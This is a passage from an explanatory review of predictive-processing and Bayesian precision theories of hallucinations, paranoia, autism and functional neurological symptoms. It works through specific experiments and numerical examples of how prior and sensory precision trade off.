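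All the pictures showed faces and all the clips contained speech, so "yes" was always the correct answer. Pokorny and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the age and sex of each face they reported, and the link with symptoms remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on these questions. This makes indiscriminate guessing a less likely explanation, but they accept that they cannot rule out a response bias.

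Tarasi and Romei (2026), in *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures*, instead controlled what people expected. In one experiment, 80 healthy adults looked for faint grey circles in a checkerboard after a cue that gave the probability of a target as 30%, 50% or 70%. In another, 62 adults judged whether dots were drifting left or right, and the cue was either uninformative or correct 70% of the time. In both, people with more psychosis-like experiences relied less on what they saw and more on the cue. They were also less sensitive to the stimuli.

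The lower sensitivity could explain the greater reliance on the cue. Sensitivity can be measured as the distance between the average sensory signals with and without a target, in units of the noise. After a 70% cue, an ideal observer moves the boundary between "no" and "yes" by 0.85 divided by their sensitivity. The shift is 0.71 for an observer with a sensitivity of 1.2 and 0.85 for one with a sensitivity of 1. The less sensitive observer follows the cue more closely, but both have the same prior and use it correctly. Tarasi and Romei acknowledge this possibility, in which case the result would reflect an accurate response to noisier signals.

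Previous trials affected responses differently in the two tasks. Most people were less likely to report a target if the previous trial had contained one, but this effect was weaker in people with more psychosis-like experiences. In the motion task, people with more of these experiences tended to switch away from their previous answer. Formal comparisons between the tasks supported these differences, but one of them was significant only in a one-sided test. A single parameter for the strength of the prior would not easily explain both effects.

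### Strong priors and weak priors

The birdsong simulation by Adams and colleagues started from weak high-level expectations, whereas Powers and colleagues explain hallucinations by strong ones. On the weak-expectation account, prediction errors have too much influence, so chance events seem important and a delusion may develop to explain them. Alotaibi (2026) reviews both accounts in *Predictive coding in psychopathology* and concludes that it is unresolved whether expectations are too weak or too strong.

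Hallucinations and delusions may involve opposite changes in the use of prior knowledge. *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs Are Associated With Shifts Toward Different Types* tested how well people without a psychotic illness could use prior knowledge to recognise figures in ambiguous images. Prior knowledge helped people more if their unusual experiences were mainly perceptual, and less if they mainly had unusual beliefs. This would fit strong priors in hallucinations and weak ones in delusions, at least for the kind of knowledge used in this task.

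Alternatively, the change may depend on where the expectation comes from. In *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) first asked 92 people to distinguish distorted words from similar sounds that contained no intelligible speech. The half with more hallucination-like experiences were worse at this when the sounds were clearest, and were more willing to say they had heard a word.

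In a second experiment, 98 people heard a badly distorted word. They either typed their own guess or saw a written word, which the researchers said was a speech-recognition program's guess and could be wrong. They then heard five increasingly clear versions of a word that either matched the guess or didn't. To match a participant's own guess, the researchers generated a recording of what the participant had typed.

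People with more hallucination-like experiences held on longer to their own wrong guesses. They were no more influenced by wrong written words, and they benefited less from correct ones. The effect was again small. Scoring 60 points higher on the questionnaire, about one standard deviation, was associated with a shift of less than 0.04 towards one's own wrong guess, on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect may also have been partly due to reluctance to change an answer after committing to it.

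Batkovskyte and colleagues suggest that hallucination-prone people overestimate the precision of expectations they generate themselves and underestimate the precision of those from outside. But Tarasi and Romei's cues also came from outside, and people with more psychosis-like experiences followed them more closely. The instructions might explain the difference, since Tarasi and Romei's participants knew exactly how reliable the cues were, while Batkovskyte and colleagues' participants were told only that the speech program was "not always accurate". The results don't fit a simple contrast between hallucinations and delusions, because people with more delusion-like beliefs also relied more on their own guesses.

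Other proposals place strong and weak priors at different levels of the brain's hierarchy. Low-level expectations about basic features of a sound might be imprecise, while expectations about words and meanings are too precise, perhaps to compensate. Pokorny and colleagues propose that the difference depends on the stage of illness. People at high risk of psychosis reported more faces than other participants in their study, whereas people with chronic schizophrenia usually report fewer. They suggest that strong priors make people vulnerable to psychosis, but that people later have difficulty assembling the parts of an image, which hides the effect. They also point out that small studies of a weak effect will sometimes find the opposite effect by chance.

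Any of these proposals could be right, but they make the theory harder to test. If researchers decide after an experiment which level or source was involved, they can explain a strong prior, a weak one or no difference. To test the theory, they would need to measure expectations at two levels in the same patients and predict the pattern in advance. They could test the proposal about stages of illness more easily, by following people at high risk over several years. If it is right, those who become chronically ill should go from reporting more faces than other people to reporting fewer.

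### Paranoia and expected volatility

Research on paranoia has focused on the third level of the filter, which models people's beliefs about how fast things change. Suthaharan, Castiello and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Protects Behavior from Volatile Beliefs Linked to Paranoia*, analysed choices by 486 people in a game with three options, such as decks of cards. At first, the options won on 90%, 50% and 10% of turns. The best option changed from time to time, and halfway through the 160 turns the chances became 80%, 40% and 20%, which made it harder to tell bad luck from a real change.

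The 99 people above a clinical cut-off for paranoia were more likely to switch away from an option that had just won, by about 1.1 standard deviations. In the fitted model, they also expected more volatility at the start of the game, by about 0.6 standard deviations. People who switched more after winning did worse overall.

*Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* had already reported that paranoid people start with a higher expectation of volatility. *Assumed shared belief about conspiracy theories in social networks protects paranoid individuals* used larger samples, with 831 people choosing between decks and 707 choosing between collaborators. The two versions gave similar results, which suggests that paranoid people's expectation of change is not limited to how other people behave. These studies are not all independent replications, because Suthaharan and colleagues reanalysed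 data from the same line of research.

Someone who expects volatility has no obvious reason to leave a winning option. In the filter, expected volatility makes people learn faster, so a win should make the option more attractive. The explanation probably lies in the response model. *Paranoia and belief updating during a crisis* describes a version in which choices become more random as expected volatility rises. A participant who chooses at random for another reason, such as boredom or confusion, could therefore appear to expect a volatile world.

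Suthaharan and colleagues excluded participants who failed basic checks. They also tested the fitting procedure by simulating players with known parameters and checking whether it could recover them. This test is useful, but because the simulated players follow the same model, it cannot detect a real person whose choices are random for a reason the model leaves out.

The parameter may also not be specific to paranoia. *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations About the Statistics* uses it to study anxiety and loss of pleasure. *Excessive Switching in OCD and Paranoia Arises From Different Deficits in Belief-Updating* reports that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder also switch too often, but that the model explains their switching differently. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* adds that the abnormality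 can vary with what a person believes.

Expected volatility may not lead to erratic choices in everyone. Suthaharan and colleagues asked participants to describe their strategies and had GPT-4 score how well organised the descriptions were. From low to high expected volatility, switching after a win rose by 22 percentage points among people with less organised descriptions and by 7 points among those with more organised ones. But the overall test of this interaction was not significant, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

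Powers and colleagues found that as the link between checkerboard and tone weakened, people with a psychotic illness were slower to recognise that it was changing. This is compatible with the seemingly contradictory work on paranoia if paranoid people start with a high expectation of change and then adjust it too little. The results may also differ simply because one task involved detecting a tone and the other choosing a card, with different participants and response models.

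### Which mechanisms could produce hallucinations?

In *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025) compared possible mechanisms in a single model. Their simulated observer tries to detect a signal by combining the evidence with an expectation learned from earlier trials. It also learns how rewarding it is to say yes. The researchers altered one part of the model at a time, considering only changes that excess dopamine could plausibly cause. They then checked whether the observer reproduced two well-established findings: people who hallucinate say yes more often, and they are more confident when they report a signal that is not there.

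| Alteration | More "yes" responses | More confident false reports | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier senses | No | Yes | No |
| Faster learning about signals or rewards | No | Yes | No |
| Slower learning about signals or rewards | No | No | No |
| Initial bias towards yes, with slower learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning more when a signal is present than when it is absent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
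| Learning more from reward than from its absence | No | Yes | No |
| Learning most when a signal is present and rewarded | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The failure of slower learning is a problem for one version of the strong-prior theory. Buck and colleagues treat a strong prior as a low learning rate, because an observer that learns slowly keeps its expectations despite contrary evidence. But an observer that starts with no expectation either way has none to keep. It would need to expect a signal from the beginning and then be slow to learn otherwise.

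The model does not test the parameter ν from the study by Powers and colleagues, because it always combines the prior and the evidence at full strength. But the same reasoning applies to ν in a task where half the trials contain a signal. If a person thinks a signal is as likely as not, giving that expectation more weight will not make them say yes more often. In the experiment by Powers and colleagues, the pairing with the checkerboard gave people the reason they needed to expect a signal, but in an ordinary detection task they must already expect one.

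An expectation of this kind does not require a wrong precision estimate. Someone who thinks voices are more common than they are has a false belief about the world, even if they judge the reliability of their hearing correctly. Part of the liberal bias in people who hallucinate could therefore come from what they expect rather than how much weight they give that expectation.

Buck and colleagues also found that standard detection tasks cannot reliably distinguish between the mechanisms that passed. In most such tasks, the proportion of signals stays constant and any reward depends on being correct, so expecting a signal and preferring to say "yes" have similar effects. They propose varying the two separately, by changing how often a signal appears and how often "yes" earns an extra reward, and asking participants how confident they are. In their simulations, these changes made the parameters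 easier to recover.

### Two precisions and one ratio

Even a perfect estimate of ν would not show which precision is abnormal, because ν is a ratio. Suppose one person has a prior precision of 1 and takes their senses to have a precision of 0.25, while for another person the two values are 4 and 1. Both give a prediction error a weight of 0.2, so if their priors are centred on 0, both will estimate 2 when the input is 10.

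Benrimoh and colleagues describe overconfident priors and underweighted senses as two forms of the same imbalance. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* uses evidence that people weight prior beliefs more strongly than sensory evidence to argue that their priors are too precise, though it also considers alternatives to strong priors. This evidence would equally support the view that they trust their senses too little.

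Confidence reports could help distinguish the two people. The first person's final estimate has a precision of 1.25, so they expect to be off by about 0.9. The second person's has a precision of 5, so they expect to be off by about 0.45. If researchers asked each person for a range that probably contains the true value, the second person's range should be half as wide. The researchers would need to check separately whether either person is generally overconfident.

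This works when people estimate a quantity, such as a length of time. It works less well when they only decide whether there was a tone, because their belief is then a single probability, and different pairs of precisions with the same ratio produce the same probability. In the experiment by Powers and colleagues, confidence can help distinguish people who believe they heard a tone from people who only said they did, but it cannot show whether their priors are too precise or their estimates of sensory precision are too low.

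Researchers could also change one of the precisions and see how people adjust. Suppose they add noise with a variance of 3 to the signal. The first person's assumed sensory variance rises from 4 to 7, so the weight on a prediction error falls from 0.2 to 0.125. The second person's rises from 1 to 4, so the weight falls from 0.2 to about 0.06. Their answers to an input of 10, which used to be identical, are now about 1.3 and 0.6.

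Experiments on time perception have varied the precision of the prior. *Effects of Hallucination Proneness and Sensory Resolution on Prior Biases* describes earlier work in which people with schizophrenia reproduced the duration of tones. Patients with more severe hallucinations relied more on their prior expectations, especially when the durations varied widely. The study itself found a similar pattern in hallucination-prone people without a diagnosis. A wide range of durations makes the prior less precise, so people should rely on it less, but those prone to hallucinations may not have done so.

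However, a low estimate of sensory precision could have a similar effect. Suppose the correct prior precision is 4 for a narrow range and 1 for a wide one, and the actual sensory precision is 1. The correct weight on a prediction error is then 0.2 for the narrow range and 0.5 for the wide one. Someone who keeps the prior precision at 4 for the wide range will use a weight of 0.2 for both. Someone who adjusts the prior correctly but takes their sensory precision to be 0.25 will use about 0.06 for the narrow range and 0.2 for the wide one. Both people rely too much on expectation for the wide range, and to the same extent, but only the second also does so for the narrow range.

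Adding noise or changing the range of durations can therefore separate the two precisions only if researchers also know how well people register the change. Someone who does not register the added noise will keep the old weight, whichever pair of precisions they started with.

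## Behavioural experiments on autism

The same ratio poses a problem for theories of autism. Most predict that autistic people rely less on their expectations and more on current sensory signals than other people do, but they disagree about which quantity in the ratio the brain gets wrong.

### Four proposals and a reply

The debate began when Pellicano and Burr proposed in *When the world becomes 'too real'* (2012) that autistic people have "hypo-priors", priors with unusually low precision. Their perception would then stay closer to what their senses register, which could explain why some studies have found autistic people less susceptible to illusions. As *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* points out, someone with a weak enough prior that faces are convex would correctly see a hollow mask as hollow.

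In *An aberrant precision account of autism* (2014), Lawson, Rees and Friston suggest that the problem is more likely to be the estimate of sensory precision, which the brain fails to lower when the context calls for it. They connect this with sensory attenuation, which the simulated agents needed to press on themselves. Repetitive movements such as hand flapping might then help by producing sensations the person can predict.

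In the same year, Van de Cruys and colleagues proposed that the autistic brain gives prediction errors a high precision whatever the circumstances. *Testing predictive coding theories of autism spectrum disorder* (Arthur, Vine and colleagues, 2023) links this proposal to difficulty picking up the contextual cues that people use to estimate precision. Without those cues, a trivial mismatch would lead to as much correction as an important one.

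In the fourth proposal, Lawson, Mathys and Rees (2017) argued in *Adults with autism overestimate the volatility of the sensory environment* that autistic people expect too much change in their surroundings, which would make their priors less precise. Insisting on sameness could be a way to minimise change.

In a reply to Pellicano and Burr, Brock raised the further possibility that autistic people's sensory signals may really be more precise. Angeletos Chrysaitis (2025), in *Examining and Extending Bayesian Theories of Autism*, notes that researchers have used "sensory precision" for both the actual precision of a signal and the brain's estimate of it, often without saying which they meant. The difference matters here because, on Brock's proposal, the brain's estimate could be correct.

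### Where the predictions differ

Suppose the true values of some quantity have a variance of 1. A non-autistic person correctly estimates that their prior and their signals each have a precision of 1, so they give a prediction error a weight of 0.5. An autistic person could give it a weight of 0.8 for any of three reasons.

| Case | Prior precision | Actual sensory precision | Estimated sensory precision | Weight | Variance of answers to a repeated stimulus | Average squared error | Squared error the person expects |
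|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weak prior | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Inflated sensory estimate | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Clearer signals, accurate estimate | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Most experiments measure how far expectations bias people's answers. This bias can be equally small in three people: one with clearer sensory signals, one with a weak prior, and one who overestimates how precise their signals are. Measuring bias therefore cannot distinguish them. The person with clearer signals gives more consistent answers than the other two. Those two are equally inconsistent, but the one who overestimates precision expects smaller errors than the one with the weak prior. Lawson, Rees and Friston recommend testing confidence for this reason.

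The figures assume that people report their best estimate. If they instead report a random draw from the values they consider plausible, their answers vary more and the predictions become less clear. Angeletos Chrysaitis shows that only the weak-prior theory makes a definite prediction about consistency under either assumption. It predicts that autistic people's answers should be more variable.

The table also qualifies Pellicano and Burr's claim that weak priors make perception more accurate. Weak priors reduce bias, so the average of a person's answers to a given stimulus is closer to the truth. But the answers also scatter more, and if the original prior was correct, the total error goes up.

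Researchers have to change the noise to test the idea of inflexible precision. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 4, a non-autistic person's weight on sensory evidence should fall from 0.5 to 0.2, while someone whose precision estimate is stuck at 4 will keep a weight of 0.8. To test the volatility proposal, researchers have to vary how often the rules change, because on a single trial someone who overestimates volatility looks just like someone with a weak prior.

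### Less surprised by the wrong picture

Lawson, Mathys and Rees tested 24 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults. The Transmitter's *For people with autism, unforeseen events come as no surprise* describes the task, in which participants decided whether a picture showed a face or a house. A sound before each picture usually indicated which it would be, and participants became faster as they learned the pairings. They hesitated when an unexpected picture appeared, but the autistic participants hesitated less. Those who showed the least surprise had the greatest difficulties with communication.

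Lawson and colleagues then fitted a hierarchical model of learning like the one used in the studies of paranoia. The results suggested that the autistic participants learned too much about volatility when the environment changed, and too little from individual improbable pictures. The researchers also found that the model's estimates of surprise about these changes were linked to pupil size in the autistic group. They interpret this link as a sign of heightened noradrenaline activity.

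People who believe that the rules may have changed would be less surprised by the wrong picture. For example, someone who is 80% sure that a sound predicts a face expects a house one time in five. If they suspect a change and are only 60% sure, they expect a house two times in five.

This result fits poorly with the idea that autistic people give prediction errors too much precision, which would more naturally make the wrong picture more disruptive. But a weak prior or poorer learning of the pairings would also reduce surprise, so the conclusion that volatility is the problem depends on the fitted model and cannot be drawn from the reaction times alone.

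The study's title also slightly overstates the model's result. According to Angeletos Chrysaitis, the parameter that differed controls how much a person's volatility estimate changes. Someone who revises this estimate too readily might overestimate volatility after a run of surprises and underestimate it after a period with few surprises. The researchers also looked for the effect in 57 people from the general population with varying levels of autistic traits, but Angeletos Chrysaitis describes this replication as only partially successful.

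### Learning when the rules change

Other studies have found that autistic people adapt normally to change, at least under some conditions. In *Children on the autism spectrum update their behaviour*, Manning and colleagues had 34 autistic and 32 non-autistic children choose between two options whose rewards changed over time. The groups' learning rates did not differ.

In *Prediction learning in adults with autism and its molecular correlates*, Sapey-Triomphe and colleagues used a tone that predicted what participants would see. The prediction was correct 75% of the time, and the association reversed every 16 to 32 trials. Autistic and non-autistic adults both learned the association and updated their beliefs after it reversed. In an earlier version, where the prediction was correct only 62.5% of the time, autistic adults learned the association but did not update their beliefs when it changed.

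Each trial in the earlier version gives only about a quarter as much evidence of a reversal as in the later one, so reversals are much harder to notice. The researchers in the later study also told participants that the association could change. Autistic people may therefore have trouble noticing subtle changes that nobody has warned them about, which is a narrower problem than a general belief that the world is unstable.

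*Predicting emotional valence in autism*, a preregistered study from 2026, distinguishes tonic volatility, the baseline rate of change a person assumes, from phasic volatility, which reflects how they react to sudden change. The researchers found no difference in tonic volatility between autistic and non-autistic adults, so the study does not support the idea that autistic people always expect more change. Phasic volatility seemed to have more influence in the autistic group, with a posterior probability of 92.5%, just below the researchers' threshold of 95%. If the model is right, those are odds of about 12 to 1, which is suggestive evidence that autistic people react more strongly to sudden change.

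Shi, Allenmark and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Processing in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, asked 32 autistic and 32 non-autistic people to reproduce durations that varied in how much they changed from trial to trial. Most models combine judging the current duration with updating the expectation for the next one, but theirs separates the two steps. According to the summary in *Predicting emotional valence in autism*, autistic adults gave sensory input too much weight only when updating their expectation. If this is right, an autistic and a non-autistic person might judge a long tone identically, but the autistic person would then be quicker to expect another long one.

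This could explain why some studies find normal use of priors and others do not, since the result would depend on whether the task measures the current judgement or the updating. It remains unclear whether autistic people update too fast, as Shi and colleagues' result suggests, or too slowly after a change, as the earlier experiment with tones suggests. Alotaibi considers it an open question whether priors in autism are weak or just inflexible.

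Overestimated volatility may not be specific to autism either, since it also appears in research on paranoia. Kreis, Biegler and colleagues (2021), in *Overestimation of volatility in schizophrenia and autism*, remarked that almost no studies had compared how the two conditions affect judgements of uncertainty. If the same error occurs in both, something else must explain why it leads one person to insist on sameness and another to become suspicious of people.

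### Lifting objects and intercepting a ball

To test whether any of these theories could explain how autistic people move, Arthur and colleagues fitted learning models to data from two earlier experiments.

One of these experiments used the fact that people expect large objects to be heavy and grip them accordingly. Participants lifted four plastic cylinders eight times each. Two were large and two small, and each size came in a 355-gram and a 490-gram version, so size did not predict weight. The researchers measured how fast grip force rose before participants could feel the weight, because this reflects only the weight they expected. There were 29 people in each group, but the data from three autistic participants were unusable.

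The models showed no persistent abnormality in how autistic people used priors or weighted their senses. However, the experiment had only a 50% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Most of the observed differences were much smaller than that, so a large abnormality in this task is unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. Arthur and colleagues also classified each grip only by whether the person expected size to predict weight, which discarded information about how strong the expectation was.

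In the other experiment, participants intercepted a bouncing ball in virtual reality. The original report, *An examination of active inference in autistic adults using immersive virtual reality*, supported the volatility theory. Autistic participants' gaze differed less between expected and unexpected bounces, as if the unexpected ones surprised them less. They also restricted their swing throughout, whereas non-autistic participants did so only when the ball's behaviour was volatile. The report suggests that autistic participants kept their joints more fixed to reduce uncertainty. But many autistic people have motor difficulties, which could also make them swing cautiously in every condition.

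Arthur and colleagues modelled the eye movements and reached a different conclusion. Autistic participants had difficulty adjusting their learning rate when volatility changed, but the results did not support the claim that they perceive the environment as persistently volatile. Someone who behaves the same way under stable and volatile conditions may expect constant change, or may not register the difference between the conditions. The modelling favours the second explanation. Arthur and colleagues also reject generally weak priors and persistently high precision as explanations, and argue that autistic people have trouble adjusting precision to the context.

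### Reviewing 83 studies

In *10 years of Bayesian theories of autism*, Angeletos Chrysaitis and Seriès (2023) reviewed 83 experimental studies of autism and autistic traits published between 2012 and 2021. The full text is included in Angeletos Chrysaitis's later thesis. They asked whether priors had less influence relative to sensory signals, as most Bayesian theories of autism predict. Of the 92 findings that clearly involved both a prior and sensory evidence, 51% showed no significant difference, 37% went in the predicted direction and 7% went in the opposite direction.

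The typical study comparing autistic and non-autistic people had only 44 participants. The reviewers estimated that studies of this question had about a 42% chance of detecting a real effect, so the many null results are weak evidence that no effect exists. But if there were no effect, only about 2.5% of studies should find a significant result in the predicted direction by chance. Selective publication could account for some of the significant results beyond that 2.5%, though the reviewers found no sign of strong selection.

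Results vary with how people acquired the prior expectation. Autistic people usually rely on expectations they bring to the laboratory as much as non-autistic people do. In one study, 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic participants relied equally on the assumption that light comes from above when judging whether a shape was convex. When people had to pick up a new regularity during the task without being told about it, studies were evenly split between finding a weaker influence of priors in autistic people and finding no difference. Fewer studies found a difference when the researchers explained the regularity. The more recent *Reduced Context Updating but Intact Visual Priors in Autism* fits this pattern.

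A general weakness of priors should affect old and new expectations alike, so the pattern suggests that the difficulty lies in forming or revising expectations. The reviewers are cautious about this explanation because it predicts more trouble with implicit learning than with explicit learning, and research on learning has found the opposite in autistic people.

### Precision that is unusual but accurate

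Few studies have tried to estimate the precision of priors and the precision of sensory evidence separately. In 2018, Karvelis and colleagues showed faint moving dots to 83 people from the general population. Two directions were more common than the others, and participants came to expect them. People with more autistic traits were less biased towards these directions and less likely to report dots that were not there. Weak priors would not explain why their answers were also less variable.

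The original analysis assumed that people's estimates of their sensory precision were correct. Angeletos Chrysaitis reanalysed the data without this assumption. People with more autistic traits tended to have higher actual sensory precision, although the correlation was only 0.21 and was not quite statistically significant. Autistic traits were not related to prior precision or to estimated sensory precision.

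Angeletos Chrysaitis takes this as weak support for Brock and as evidence against the theories of Pellicano and Burr, Lawson and colleagues, and Van de Cruys and colleagues. The evidence against those theories is less convincing than the support for Brock. In simulations with known values, the fitted and true values correlated at 0.83 for actual precision, 0.41 for prior precision and 0.30 for estimated sensory precision. The method recovers estimated sensory precision so poorly that it could easily miss a real difference in it.

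Other studies suggest that autistic people's sensory signals are noisier than average. When Karaminis and colleagues asked 23 autistic and 23 non-autistic participants to reproduce time intervals, the autistic group's answers were closer to the average interval, the opposite of what most theories predict. Karaminis and colleagues concluded that the autistic group's priors were less precise, but that their sensory signals were less precise still. In Noel and colleagues' study of self-motion, autistic people relied more on a prior for slow movement, apparently also because their sensory signals were noisier. The difference disappeared once participants received feedback.

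Autistic people may therefore have clearer signals than average in some tasks and noisier ones in others. If their brains correctly estimate how noisy these signals are, their precision estimates are unusual but not wrong, unless we define the average person's estimate as correct for everyone.

The studies of time intervals and self-motion cannot confirm that the estimates are correct, however, because their models assumed it. A better test is to measure the reliability of two senses separately and see whether people weight them accordingly when they use both. Zaidel and colleagues did this with 14 autistic and 22 non-autistic participants, who judged their own movement from vision and from their sense of balance. Visual noise affected the autistic participants more, but they combined the two senses optimally. This is good evidence that the weights suited their own signals, though from a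 small group. (Measurements of how much neural responses vary from trial to trial could provide a more direct check on the noise.)

The same study also found evidence of inflexibility. After repeated exposure to pure visual noise, the autistic participants adjusted less than the others and kept relying on a signal that was no longer informative. A precision estimate could therefore be right for a person's ordinary circumstances and become wrong when those circumstances change.

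### Errors about the world and errors about a signal

If these theories describe real errors, the errors are about different things. A volatility estimate is about how fast the world changes. In an experiment, the researchers decide how often a tone changes its meaning, so the participant's estimate can be right or wrong. Someone who overestimates volatility is wrong about the tones and pictures, even if they correctly judge how reliable every signal in their brain is.

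Prior precision is similar in this respect. If someone expects durations to vary more than they really do, the person is wrong about the durations. But a prior can also be imprecise because the person has seen few examples, and then low confidence in it is appropriate.

A sensory precision estimate concerns how reliable a signal is, which depends partly on the person's own senses and partly on conditions such as lighting. Two people looking at the same dots can need different estimates, so researchers cannot tell from the stimulus alone whether an estimate is right. Errors about sensory precision are therefore harder to establish than errors about volatility. They are also more relevant to self-representation, because they might be errors about the person's own perceptual system.

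Inflexibility is harder to classify. A precision estimate that never changes is faulty, like the stuck fuel gauge, because it fails to adjust, but whether it is wrong on a given occasion depends on how precise the signal is.

Overestimating the precision of their senses can also lead a person to overestimate volatility. If someone repeatedly measures a quantity that never changes, with a noise variance of 4, the average squared difference between successive readings will be 8. If they believe the noise variance is only 0.25, they will expect an average of 0.5, and can explain the remaining 7.5 only by supposing that the quantity itself keeps changing. A researcher whose model assumes that the person judges their sensory noise correctly will detect the overestimated volatility but miss the underestimated noise that caused it.

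## Experiments on functional neurological symptoms and persistent bodily symptoms

In functional disorders, the brain may misjudge signals from the person's own muscles, skin, heart and sense of balance. This makes these disorders a natural place to investigate whether a precision estimate can be wrong about the person who has it.

Functional neurological symptoms are also common. According to Edwards, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian account of 'hysteria'*, neurologists diagnose about 16% of their patients with a disorder of this kind. In the largest follow-up study, of 1,030 patients, only 0.4% later received a diagnosis of the undetected disease that some doctors used to assume these patients had.

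### How an expectation becomes a symptom

Edwards and colleagues give a single explanation for symptoms as different as tremor, paralysis, numbness and pain. The symptoms often begin with a physical event such as an injury, an infection or a panic attack. Suppose someone hurts a leg and can hardly use it for a week. The injury produces strong and alarming signals, and the brain gives them too much precision, perhaps because the person is anxious or has seen serious illness in the family. High precision speeds up learning, so the brain quickly comes to expect a weak leg, and it holds this expectation so firmly that it persists after the leg has healed.

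The expectation of weakness belongs to a middle level of the brain's hierarchy, above raw sensation but below conscious intention. In predictive processing, attending to something means raising the precision of the brain activity that concerns it, so attending to the leg raises the precision of the expectation. Suppose the leg's true strength is 10, the person expects 2, and the signals from the leg have a precision of 1. If the expectation has a precision of 0.25, the prediction error gets a weight of 0.8 and the perceived strength is 8.4. If attention raises the expectation's precision to 4, the weight falls to 0.2 and the perceived strength falls to 3.6.

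An expectation can also change the movement itself. In active inference, reflexes carry out the brain's predictions, so an expectation that a limb will shake or move weakly makes it do so.

The higher levels of the brain then have to account for the weakness. They directed attention to the leg without predicting what it would do, which Edwards and colleagues compare to attending to part of a scene without knowing what will appear there. The weakness therefore comes as a surprise, and the person takes it for a sign of illness. The brain has thus given too much weight to an expectation about the body and failed to recognise its own part in the result.

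The same process could produce a sensation without a stimulus. Sensory nerves fire at random, and a brain that firmly expects a sensation may mistake this noise for one. Edwards and colleagues cite an experiment in which healthy people felt touches paired with a light, and sometimes felt a touch when only the light came on. People who reported more bodily symptoms in everyday life made this mistake more often.

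Edwards and colleagues do not say whether the fault begins in the expectation or in attention. This makes the account easier to apply to different patients, but harder to refute. Lao-Rodríguez and colleagues' warning about inferring precision from symptoms alone also applies here.

### Symptoms that fade with distraction

The best-known evidence comes from the neurologist's examination. A patient with functional weakness may be unable to push a leg down when asked. But when the doctor asks the patient to lift the other leg, the weak leg pushes down automatically. This is called Hoover's sign. Similarly, if a patient with functional tremor taps a rhythm with another limb, the tremor changes frequency and sometimes matches the rhythm of the tapping. Parkinson's tremor, by contrast, gets worse with distraction.

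These signs count against an older theory, dating back to the French psychologist Pierre Janet, that functional symptoms result from a loss of attention to part of the body. If that were right, distraction should make the symptoms worse.

Expectations also affect functional symptoms. Some patients report a narrow, tube-like field of vision that has the same width whether the doctor measures it nearby or far away. When disease narrows the visual field, the field still widens with distance. In functional dystonia, an injection of botulinum toxin can relax a muscle immediately, although the drug takes at least 24 to 48 hours to work.

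None of this shows that attention acts by changing precision. Athletes sometimes "choke" when they concentrate on the mechanics of a practised movement, probably because slow, deliberate control interferes with a skill that normally runs automatically. Edwards and colleagues themselves use this interference to explain why some patients suddenly cannot move, speak or swallow. The same interference could also explain Hoover's sign without any change in a precision estimate.

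Numbness is harder to test this way, because asking whether a patient can feel something draws attention to it. The claim that one mechanism explains both lost sensation and abnormal movement is therefore partly extrapolated from movement.

### Real symptoms and feigned ones

On this account, a functional tremor is a real tremor. The muscles contract because reflexes fulfil a prediction, as they do in ordinary movement. Functional pain is also real, since everyone's pain depends on expectations as well as signals from the body. When a person feigns a tremor, the higher levels of the brain predict the shaking because the person intends it, but they do not predict it in a patient with a functional tremor.

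Patients may still have some control over their attention, but a patient who chooses to attend to an arm does not choose to make it shake, just as someone who looks out of a window does not choose what is outside. Patients also do not choose what they expect. Edwards and colleagues point out that nobody asks whether people with delusions hold their beliefs voluntarily.

The argument explains how a symptom could be involuntary but does not prove that any particular symptom is. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that functional and feigned symptoms look almost identical on objective measures. Hoover's sign cannot distinguish them, because someone pretending to have a paralysed leg might also forget to keep it still when distracted.

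A study of tremor provides better evidence. Patients kept a diary of their tremor while wearing a device that recorded it. Those with functional tremor shook for less than 30 minutes a day but reported tremor for at least 80% of their waking hours. Patients with other kinds of tremor also overestimated how long they shook, but by much less. All the patients knew the purpose of the study, so anyone who was faking would have had little reason to report tremor that the device would not record.

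Edwards and colleagues suggest that patients find a tremor whenever they check for one, because checking brings it on. Each observation would then be correct, and the mistake would be to assume that the tremor continues when nobody is paying attention to it.

### Pressing on one's own finger

Edwards and colleagues also predicted, before anyone had tested it, that patients with functional symptoms would do better than healthy people at the force-matching task, as patients with schizophrenia do. Pareés, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Loss of sensory attenuation in patients with functional (psychogenic) movement disorders*, tested 14 patients and 14 healthy people with forces of 1 to 3 newtons. The healthy participants used more force when they pressed directly on their own finger than when they operated a robot that pressed on it, but the patients did not.

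This result is hard to explain by feigning, since someone pretending to be ill is unlikely to think of performing unusually well. Macerollo, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory Attenuation Assessed by Sensory Evoked Potentials in Functional Movement Disorders*, found a related difference between 17 patients and 17 healthy people without asking them to judge anything. The researchers stimulated a nerve in the arm as participants began to move their thumb, and the patients' brain responses did not show the usual reduction.

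The two studies are small and share two authors. They are the only studies of functional neurological disorder that *The role of sensory attenuation in symptomatic and healthy individuals* describes in its review of the field. A larger study may follow. Western University's *Study of Sensory Attenuation in Functional Movement Disorders* will also use force-matching, with a planned sample of 35 patients and 35 healthy people, according to Veeva's entry for the study.

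The prediction was successful, but it does not follow very directly from the theory, because relying too heavily on expectations would not obviously make patients feel their own force more accurately. Edwards and colleagues reasoned largely by analogy with schizophrenia, and suggested that abnormal expectations might make the brain overweight sensations that agree with them. Brown and colleagues' simulated agent provides a clearer explanation. It failed to lower its sensory precision during movement, and it could move only because its high-level predictions were also very precise. A patient could therefore have too much precision in both sensory signals and high-level predictions.

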